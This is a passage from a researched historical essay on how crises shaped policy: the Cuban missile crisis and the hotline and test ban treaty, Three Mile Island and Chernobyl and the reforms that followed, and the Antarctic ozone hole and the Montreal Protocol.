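Miller traces the idea of a direct link between the leaders to 1958. Two years later Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev that ended "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, but neither the military nor the State Department approved. Diplomats disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge.

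By the summer of 1962 the American and Soviet governments had both formally proposed better communications between heads of government. According to the history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the proposal appeared in an American draft treaty of 18 April and in Soviet amendments of 16 July. Both texts were part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its measures from the rest of its programme, so the hotline could not be adopted on its own.

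On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States separated the hotline proposal from the package. It submitted a paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva listing several measures against accidental war that governments could adopt one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963. American officials had not expected this and attributed it to the missile crisis. On 20 June, the two governments signed the hotline agreement, their first bilateral agreement on arms control, and it took effect that day.

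The hotline agreement came 241 days after Kennedy's broadcast on 22 October. The delay before the crisis was about four years, or about two if Gorkin's letter counts as the first public warning. After four years without an agreement, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance of one in the next year and about an 11 percent chance within 241 days. The details of the case are stronger evidence than this figure that the crisis led to the agreement. The technology and the two leaders were the same in April 1963 as in July 1962, but in between both men had tried to settle a nuclear confrontation by telegram.

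The hotline began working on 30 August 1963 and cut the time a message took from hours to minutes. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a red telephone. One ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the other by radio through Tangier. The two governments chose text because leaders on a telephone would have depended on hurried translation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020).

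The hotline sped up communication, but the messages were not always calming. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages over it, mostly to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Johnson of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Even so, the hotline addressed the weakness exposed by the missile crisis more directly than most of the 1962 drug law addressed the failures behind thalidomide.

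### From the settlement to the Moscow treaty

Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to the test ban on the day the crisis ended. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their messages of 28 October quotes Kennedy's hope that the two could make progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger". He gave priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that with the Cuban crisis over they could solve "a far simpler question", ending nuclear tests. He also dropped his opposition to inspections in principle and offered two or three a year.

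Kennedy replied on 28 December. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he wrote that the United States had already reduced its demand from 12 to 20 inspections a year to 8 to 10, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would move as well. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already said two to four would be enough, but Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned no figure below eight. American and Soviet officials met ten times in January 1963 to discuss inspections and seismic stations, and the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January. The United States eventually offered to accept seven inspections, according to Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev kept his offer at three.

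In April Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University. He called for reducing Cold War tensions and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to an article on ZNetwork, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned against testing and had visited Khrushchev, persuaded Kennedy to give the speech and wrote part of it. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

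On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew both his offer of inspections and his demand for a complete ban. He was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be detected without inspectors. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him on 15 July, he refused to allow even one inspection. He compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon.

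The negotiators agreed on a text in ten days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, 287 days after Kennedy's broadcast. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October, 353 days after the broadcast. The broadcast itself had come more than eight and a half years after Castle Bravo.

### How much the crisis explains

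The letters that the two leaders exchanged just before the crisis show that the negotiators were already very close to a treaty, so the crisis may have been less decisive than the dates alone suggest. Laplace's rule, which doesn't account for how close the negotiators were, gives a 1 in 10 chance of a treaty in the next year after eight full years without one, and about an 8 percent chance within 287 days. Counting only the four years since talks opened in Geneva raises the 287-day chance to about 13 percent.

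On 28 September 1962, in the letter *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev offered to immediately sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if all the nuclear powers also stopped testing underground for five years while they negotiated on those tests. Kennedy replied in October, before he announced the missiles in Cuba. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he wrote that they were "within striking distance" of a treaty on the first three kinds of test and suggested 1 January 1963 as the target date. They signed the treaty seven months after that date.

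The remaining obstacle was the five-year pause. Kennedy did not want to send the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. Khrushchev argued that a treaty without a pause would mislead the world into thinking the arms race was ending, and said he could not sign one. Ten months later he signed a treaty without a pause, so the crisis contributed to it only to the extent that it changed his mind.

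Several historians think the Cuban missile crisis was at least partly responsible for the test ban treaty. *Crises as Catalysts*, an essay on the history website Not Even Past, presents the crisis as a spur to arms control. Burr and Montford write that its dangers made both sides more interested in a test ban, and Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 supports this. Yet the two sides still did not agree on inspections in January 1963, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban out of hand until late that spring.

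Others give more weight to fallout. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, the historian Lawrence Wittner credits public opinion and antinuclear activism with Kennedy's decision to sign. Kennedy's message of October 1962 fits this view, since he justified a partial ban by the fallout from tests in the air. Fallout explains well which tests the treaty covered, but it explains the date less well, because it had alarmed people since 1954 and the Soviet government had rejected partial bans in the meantime. However, the record number of tests in 1962 strengthened the campaigners' case.

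The Soviet quarrel with China accounts better for the timing. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. While Harriman was in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy on a range of issues. Kennedy hoped a ban would slow China's work on a bomb. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. He seems to have been more concerned about China's challenge to his leadership than about its future weapons. The missile crisis had also sharpened the quarrel, since Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of giving in over Cuba, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

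Khrushchev also had a practical reason to prefer a treaty without inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". After the January talks failed, the partial ban was the only remaining version he could accept without letting inspectors in.

The crisis probably mattered most in keeping the test ban talks alive. In 1960 the loss of one spy plane wrecked a nearly finished agreement. In 1963 the two leaders kept writing to each other after their officials had failed to agree, plausibly in part because they remembered the crisis. Without it, a partial ban would still have had a fair chance within a year or two. There is a much stronger case that the crisis led to the hotline, on which the two governments had made no progress until then.

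### What the crisis did not change

The treaty did not directly address the danger revealed in October 1962, a war that neither leader intended. It also did not slow the arms race. The American stockpile grew from about 25,000 warheads in 1962 to a peak of just over 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

Testing moved underground, where the United States carried out about 700 more tests after August 1963 and the Soviet Union nearly 500. This was partly because Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, who could have caused the treaty's defeat in the Senate. Kimball and Boese write that he won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. China and France never signed the treaty. China exploded its first bomb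 on 16 October 1964 and held 22 more tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. France held 50 in the South Pacific.

The treaty also weakened the movement that had demanded it. Fallout in children's milk had made the dangers of the arms race easy to picture, and the underground tests that the treaty still allowed released far less fallout. Kimball and Boese and the ZNetwork article both found that public pressure for a complete ban declined as fallout diminished. Britain's voluntary committee on drug safety had probably reduced pressure for a licensing law in a similar way. Governments did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

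Some writers credit the crisis with a larger achievement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Duck of Minerva describes the treaty as a later product of the cooperation that the crisis made possible. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, calls the hotline and the test ban "scaffolding" for the treaty but offers no evidence of a link. The best evidence for one is Kennedy's message of 28 October, in which he named proliferation as a priority.

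Yet the two governments shared this interest before the crisis. In August 1962 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told Dobrynin that both countries would be better off if no more states acquired nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was worried about a West German bomb. The Geneva conference that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been meeting since March 1962. By the time it finished, Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev had lost power, and China's test of a bomb had given Washington and Moscow a more recent reason to act than Cuba.

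## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted, but nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The accident changed how companies ran their reactors, and many people blame it for ending the construction of new ones in the United States. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments adopted two international conventions, having adopted none after Three Mile Island.

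### Warnings from 1975 to 1979

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, and it can melt if water stops flowing over it. In the early 1970s, American experts argued about whether the emergency pumps meant to supply that water would work. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes government hearings on the question that lasted 125 days and filled 22,380 pages. The hearings dealt mainly with a sudden, massive loss of water, such as from a burst main pipe.

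The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated that small leaks and minor malfunctions, combined with operators' mistakes, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the rupture of a large pipe.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a lighted candle to look for air leaks, the usual method there, and set fire to foam in a wall. The fire burned for about seven hours, destroyed some 2,000 electrical cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling and part of another's. Both reactors shut down safely and nobody was hurt. The NRC, which had taken over nuclear safety regulation two months earlier, responded with new rules on fire protection. It paid less attention to the workers' poor training and to the fact that the local sheriff didn't hear about the fire until it was out.

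The closest warning came on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, when a pressure relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to the NRC's record, the valve stuck because a relay was missing from its control circuit, and the event was a small loss-of-coolant accident, the kind of leak that Rasmussen's team had worried about. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency pumps. After 22 minutes, one of them realised that the valve was open, then closed a backup valve. The accident caused no damage because the reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power.

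Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the plant, saw what could have happened. They drafted a warning telling the owners of all its reactors not to turn off emergency cooling in such a situation, but the company never sent it. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who advised an NRC committee, had also written a report in 1977 on how a small leak could mislead operators about the amount of water in the core. Neither the company nor the NRC followed it up. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, kept pressing the matter and met two of the agency's commissioners in early March 1979. On 29 March, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, one of them asked the staff for a report on Creswell's concerns.

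The delay before the accident was eighteen months if Davis-Besse counts as the warning, or about three and a half years if the Reactor Safety Study does. Davis-Besse is the better choice because the same type of valve failed in the same way as at Three Mile Island, in a reactor by the same manufacturer. The warning had not reached the people who operated the reactors. Nobody was blocking action the way senators had blocked the oil spill bill.

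### The accident of 28 March 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed its heat to a second loop, where water boiled and the steam drove a turbine. At four in the morning some pumps in the second loop stopped, for reasons that investigators never established. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two of their valves closed, so the second loop could no longer carry heat away. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the first failure, the reactor shut down automatically.

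The accident was manageable up to this point. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it. A light in the control room showed only whether electric current was going to open the valve. The light was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. A gauge that could have revealed their mistake was behind the seven-foot-high instrument panels. More than a hundred alarm lights were flashing, and one operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

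The control room had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop, and assumed that a high enough level meant the core was covered. But the open valve was at the top of that tank, so its level stayed high while the core was losing water. The operators feared the tank would fill completely, which would have made the pressure hard to control, so they cut back the emergency water. Derivan defends them in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977 and had faced nearly the same sequence. The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

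For two days the company, the NRC and state officials gave the public conflicting information. On 30 March the governor of Pennsylvania, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 38,000 people lived that close, but The Option Space puts the number who left at around 140,000.

Radiation doses were very small. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem more than usual, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources there. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem. The core held about 64 million curies of iodine-131, one of the most hazardous reactor products, and less than 20 curies escaped. Most of the rest had dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces.

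Epidemiologists have disagreed about whether the radiation released at Three Mile Island caused cancer. In 1990 Maureen Hatch and her colleagues at Columbia University found no convincing evidence that it had. In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data and concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased with exposure. Hatch's team rejected this conclusion, and most other studies support Hatch's team. Wing's conclusion also requires the plant to have released more radiation than officially estimated.

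The damage to the Three Mile Island reactor was much worse than anyone knew at the time. A few days after the accident, the NRC estimated that 2 to 15 percent of the core was damaged. Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982, and by the late 1980s they estimated that about half of it had melted. The inquiries and reforms of 1979 and 1980 therefore responded to an accident that people thought was less serious than it was.

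### The Kemeny Commission and the reforms

President Carter appointed a commission of twelve, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission reported on 30 October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and it blamed these failures more on the whole system than on the operators. The operators' training had been shallow, their instruments were confusing, and neither Babcock and Wilcox nor the NRC had passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse. The commission described a "mindset" in which everyone worried about equipment and neglected the people who used it.

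Kemeny's commission considered recommending a halt to new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. The commission did recommend replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter's advisers accepted 38 of its 44 recommendations but rejected that one, partly because key members of Congress did not support it. Carter replaced the agency's chairman instead.

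The NRC had paused licensing while it worked out its reforms. It connected every plant to its headquarters by a dedicated telephone line, set up an office to study reports from working reactors, and placed full-time inspectors at each plant. It also required better operator training and clearer instruments. In August 1980, about 17 months after the accident, it ruled that no new reactor could start without a satisfactory emergency plan for the surrounding area. Congress also took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, but the NRC had already imposed other requirements by that point because most of them did not need a new law.

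The power companies moved faster than the regulator did in changing its formal rules. Their executives realised that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all, and they wanted to limit the NRC's growing interest in how they managed their plants. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect and rate each company's reactors. INPO has no legal authority and influences companies by reporting bad results to their senior managers in front of their peers, a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

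Embarrassment could push a utility to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators routinely slept on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then pressed the company's board until the board replaced the chief executive.

The accident at Three Mile Island prompted these reforms even though it taught specialists little that they could not have learned from the earlier event at Davis-Besse. In 1977 the NRC's investigators found a stuck valve and a mistake with the emergency pumps there, and concluded that other plants did not need to change anything. Eighteen months later, almost the same failures at Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor, frightened the public and led to a reorganisation of the agency and the industry.

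### Why Congress did less

In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts Three Mile Island with the Exxon Valdez. The effects of the nuclear accident were intangible, unlike the oil on the Alaskan coast, and the accident had less concrete results because the field was already highly polarized.

Public division over nuclear power was fairly recent. In a 1960 national survey, 64 percent of people favoured using atomic power for electricity and 6 percent opposed it. Press coverage of nuclear power increased by 400 percent between 1972 and 1976, by one estimate. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined the campaign against it, and in 1976 an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and took his complaints to the television programme *60 Minutes*. One industry executive described the opponents as "latter-day Luddites". *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened twelve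 days before the Three Mile Island accident. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power could use Three Mile Island as evidence. Opponents pointed out that a serious accident had happened after years of assurances that it was extremely unlikely. Supporters replied that the containment building had held and nobody had died. The two sides had made similar arguments after the Browns Ferry fire. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, no one could claim that the system had worked.

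Congress also lacked a ready solution. The nuclear bills that presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter had sent it were mostly meant to license reactors faster, which was not what the public wanted in April 1979. In July the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC prepare emergency plans for states that refused to do so. Senators objected that emergency planning was the states' business, while some members of Congress feared that states would refuse to plan in order to stop reactors from operating.

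Birkland's finding is compatible with the NRC's description of "sweeping changes" because he was comparing the accident with one that had led to a major statute. After Three Mile Island, the existing regulator and the industry made the changes, and they could do so without settling whether the country should have nuclear power. Kemeny's commission had also avoided that question because Carter had not asked for an answer.

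The reforms also did little to calm nearby residents. In April 1979, 69 percent of them approved of how the government had handled the accident, but a year later only 32 percent did. In March 1980 the NRC held a public meeting about releasing a small amount of radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. About 500 people attended, and some called the officials liars and murderers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had done most to challenge the industry on emergency cooling, reviewed the plan for Governor Thornburgh and agreed that the gas would not endanger anyone's health.

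### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 killed people, contaminated farmland and forced the Soviet authorities to move about 116,000 people at first and another 210,000 later. The government initially tried to hide the explosion. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after the Swedish government pressed for an explanation. The Soviet government gave a full account on 25 August, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

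Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two international conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to promptly notify others of an accident whose fallout could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and offer help.

Three Mile Island had not led to binding international agreements like those that followed Chernobyl. Foreign governments studied the American reports, sent observers and revised their own emergency plans. The IAEA reviewed its safety standards, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 began sending expert teams to inspect plants in countries that invited them. No significant radiation had left Pennsylvania, so the accident gave other countries no reason to seek commitments from their neighbours. Chernobyl's fallout over Sweden gave them that reason, and because no other accident could account for it, the Soviet government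 could not deny responsibility for long.

The Option Space gives the IAEA much of the credit for the speed of the conventions. The Soviet Union was already a member, but did not belong to Western organisations such as the OECD and might have distrusted a conference called by Western governments. The agency also employed nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The Option Space estimates that the work would have taken years without the IAEA, and cites the nine years governments spent negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea. That comparison is weak evidence because the law of the sea covers far more subjects and conflicting interests, but the point about Soviet membership is more persuasive.

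An established institution was evidently not enough to produce binding rules, since the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted only a non-binding plan after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. At the time of Chernobyl, the Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to favour openness, and the disaster had made its secrecy embarrassing.

The conventions were also easy to accept because they required governments to share information and arrange assistance but set no standards for how anyone should design or run a reactor. They resemble the hotline of 1963 and the telephone lines that the NRC installed in 1979. In all three cases, slow or poor communication had alarmed the people involved, and improving it threatened nobody's main interests. Changing the reactors themselves would have been more expensive and contentious.

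After Chernobyl, reactor operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a voluntary body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American industry had created after Three Mile Island. WANO's members inspect one another's plants, share performance data and agree on standards. Three Mile Island thus contributed to international safety, but only after Chernobyl had persuaded foreign operators that they also needed such a system.

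### Whether reactors became safer

The NRC states that its changes after Three Mile Island reduced the risk to the public. The agency is judging its own work, but independent measurements support its claim. Walker reports that from the mid-1980s American plants had consistently fewer automatic shutdowns and safety system failures, and that their workers received less radiation. The average plant produced power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s and 70 percent a decade later, and plants that break down less often also have fewer emergencies that operators could misread.

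These measurements don't show how much of the improvement the accident caused. Companies were also gaining experience with large reactors, which they had begun to build in the late 1960s, before anyone had operated one of that size. Meltdowns are so rare that the United States might have avoided another one without the reforms. The best evidence that the reforms helped is that they addressed the specific failures of 1979, such as the missing information about the relief valve, and that the industry had ignored the same problems after Davis-Besse.

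Some of the progress may not have lasted. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements of the 1970s with starting a safety culture in the nuclear industry, since activists had to learn each plant's weaknesses to oppose it. According to the article, the accident then brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, which a Republican Congress attacked in the 1990s.

### Whether the accident ended nuclear construction

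Walker's figures for orders by period make it doubtful that the Three Mile Island accident caused American utilities to stop ordering reactors, although they stopped at about the same time.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 | 2 |
| 1966–68 | 68 | 23 |
| 1971 | 23 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 | 44 |
| 1975–78 | 11 | 3 |
| 1979–85 | 0 | 0 |

Reactor orders had already fallen by about 94 percent from their peak before the accident at Three Mile Island. The 1973 oil embargo raised the price of fuel for utilities' other plants and worsened inflation, which made it expensive to borrow money for construction. An economic slump then reduced demand for electricity. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they were planning or building and cancelled nine. In March 1978 *Business Week* suggested that the industry might "collapse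 altogether" within ten years.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, make the most detailed case against blaming the accident for the decline in reactor orders. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3 percent. Utilities normally kept 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they needed at the busiest time, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more, so they had little reason to order any kind of power station. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

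About 40 percent of all the reactor cancellations happened before 1979, a figure that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The rest came in 1979 or later, but that doesn't show that the Three Mile Island accident caused them. Interest rates reached about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which would have badly hurt any company halfway through building a reactor.

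Koomey and Hultman concede that the new safety rules made some of the unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build. Walker takes a similar view and adds that the industry feared a "big shopping list" of hasty regulations. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 more plants, some of them nearly complete. The accident probably contributed to these cancellations, although neither Walker nor Koomey and Hultman can separate its effect from the effects of interest rates, weak demand and poor construction.

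The clearest case of a delay caused by the accident is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was closed for refuelling on 28 March 1979 and did not run again until October 1985. Local opposition, lawsuits and the company's own conduct kept it idle. Two of the company's supervisors cheated in their licensing examinations in 1981, and the company later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of falsifying leak tests on the reactor that had melted.

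Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree with Koomey and Hultman, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back research in nuclear physics. They estimate that if nuclear power had replaced fossil fuels, the world would have avoided about 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions, 2.3 million premature deaths and $14 trillion in health costs.

Some estimates of the reactors lost because of Three Mile Island start from the government's 1973 projection of 1,000 American nuclear plants by the year 2000. By 1978, the year before the accident, the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only about 200. Even 200 would have been many more than the country had, so the loss could still be very large. But the accident cannot explain the earlier drop in projections, which makes up much of the gap between 1,000 reactors and the number built.

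The accident better explains why orders did not recover. The NRC approved no new reactors until 2012, 33 years after the accident, and an executive who proposed one in the 1980s would have had to overcome public distrust as well as unfavorable economics. But growth in electricity demand slowed further from the early 1990s. A 1978 law had also opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors had to pay for cost overruns themselves. These investors avoided reactors, as investors did in other countries with competitive electricity markets.

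The Three Mile Island accident probably turned a slump in reactor orders into a longer halt, while the safety reforms made existing plants less dangerous. How much harm the halt did depends on what utilities built instead. Many were already choosing coal by 1977, two years before the accident, and coal plants harm people in normal operation, without a disaster that would draw attention to the harm.

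## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), like coal plants, did harm in normal use. Manufacturers had put these gases into refrigerators, spray cans and foam since the 1930s because they did not burn, corrode metal or poison anyone. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by a third or more. Twenty-eight months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments had agreed to negotiate a treaty before they knew about the "ozone hole", which many accounts treat as the treaty's cause, and they signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

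### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly break down in the lower atmosphere, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometres up. There, ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk by Albritton, an American government scientist who advised the negotiators in Montreal. Most CFCs last for about a century, so ozone would keep falling for some time even if all production stopped.

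Chlorine destroys ozone much faster over Antarctica. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the dark, extremely cold winter, and reactions on the cloud particles convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in September, it releases a large amount of chlorine at once, which destroys the ozone. The computer models of the early 1980s left out these reactions, so they did not predict the hole.

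### The 1974 warning and the aerosol ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. At a press conference, they said that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFC spray cans. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes the industry's response. Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

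Shoppers, manufacturers and one state turned away from CFC aerosols before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols at about the same time. In 1977 Congress empowered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer. Federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, four years after the 1974 warning and without a focusing event. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because cheaper propellants already existed.

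The ban also reduced the pressure for further controls, as the partial test ban had done for nuclear testing. World CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, and for a while the problem seemed to be going away on its own. The EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1983 the Academy had lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

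International talks began in 1982 and soon deadlocked. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, which they had largely done already. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity, wanted a limit on capacity instead. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and to take "appropriate" measures without specifying any. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, among many substances that might affect the ozone layer.

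The conference also passed a resolution that told the United Nations Environment Programme to continue the talks on a CFC protocol, with a conference to adopt it in 1987 if possible. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, this resolution made quick action possible after the hole became known.

### The discovery at Halley

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, which reported ground-based measurements from the British Antarctic Survey's Halley station. By 1984 the ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick in spring as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. The air circulation did not seem to have changed, so Farman and his colleagues looked for a chemical cause and suggested that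 extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about that, although later research identified different reactions.

Scientists could have discovered the ozone hole earlier. British and Japanese stations recorded low ozone in 1981, but nobody published the results or compared them with those of other stations. A Japanese scientist, Chubachi, reported the loss in 1984 without recognising its importance. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The British team had also hesitated because its figures seemed too fantastic to be true. Jonathan Shanklin, who prepared the team's paper, at first thought the loss was peculiar to Antarctica and of interest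 only to scientists.

The ozone hole had been deepening since the late 1970s, so, as with thalidomide, only the news was sudden. The harm it revealed was mostly in the future. The hole therefore fits the part of Birkland's definition about possible harm better than the part about suddenness.

### A vivid event without visible victims

The ozone hole had no casualties for newspapers to photograph, but NASA turned satellite readings into maps that showed the depleted region as a rough circle around the South Pole. Radiation is as invisible as ozone, and Birkland thought its intangible effects weakened the response to Three Mile Island, whereas the maps gave ozone loss a shape and a location. The word "hole" also helped, although it exaggerates. Ozone over Antarctica becomes much thinner for some weeks each spring and then largely recovers. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the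 Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, argue that a hole attracted attention that a "decreasing trend" never could have.

The danger was also easy to understand because people already knew that sunlight could cause skin cancer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes public fears that scientists at the South Pole would go blind, and rumours of blind sheep. David Doniger, a lawyer for an American environmental group, warned in 1986 of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". That year 79 European and American environmental groups demanded an end to CFCs within ten years.

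The hole worried people far from the equator most, because ozone loss is greatest towards the poles and light-skinned people there are the most vulnerable to skin cancer. This helps to explain why the Nordic countries and New Zealand pressed for a strong treaty. Elsewhere the alarm was weaker. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

The ozone hole made a lasting impression on the American public. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, quotes the observation that it had "arrived as a concept" while the greenhouse effect was still on its way.

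### DuPont and the Reagan administration

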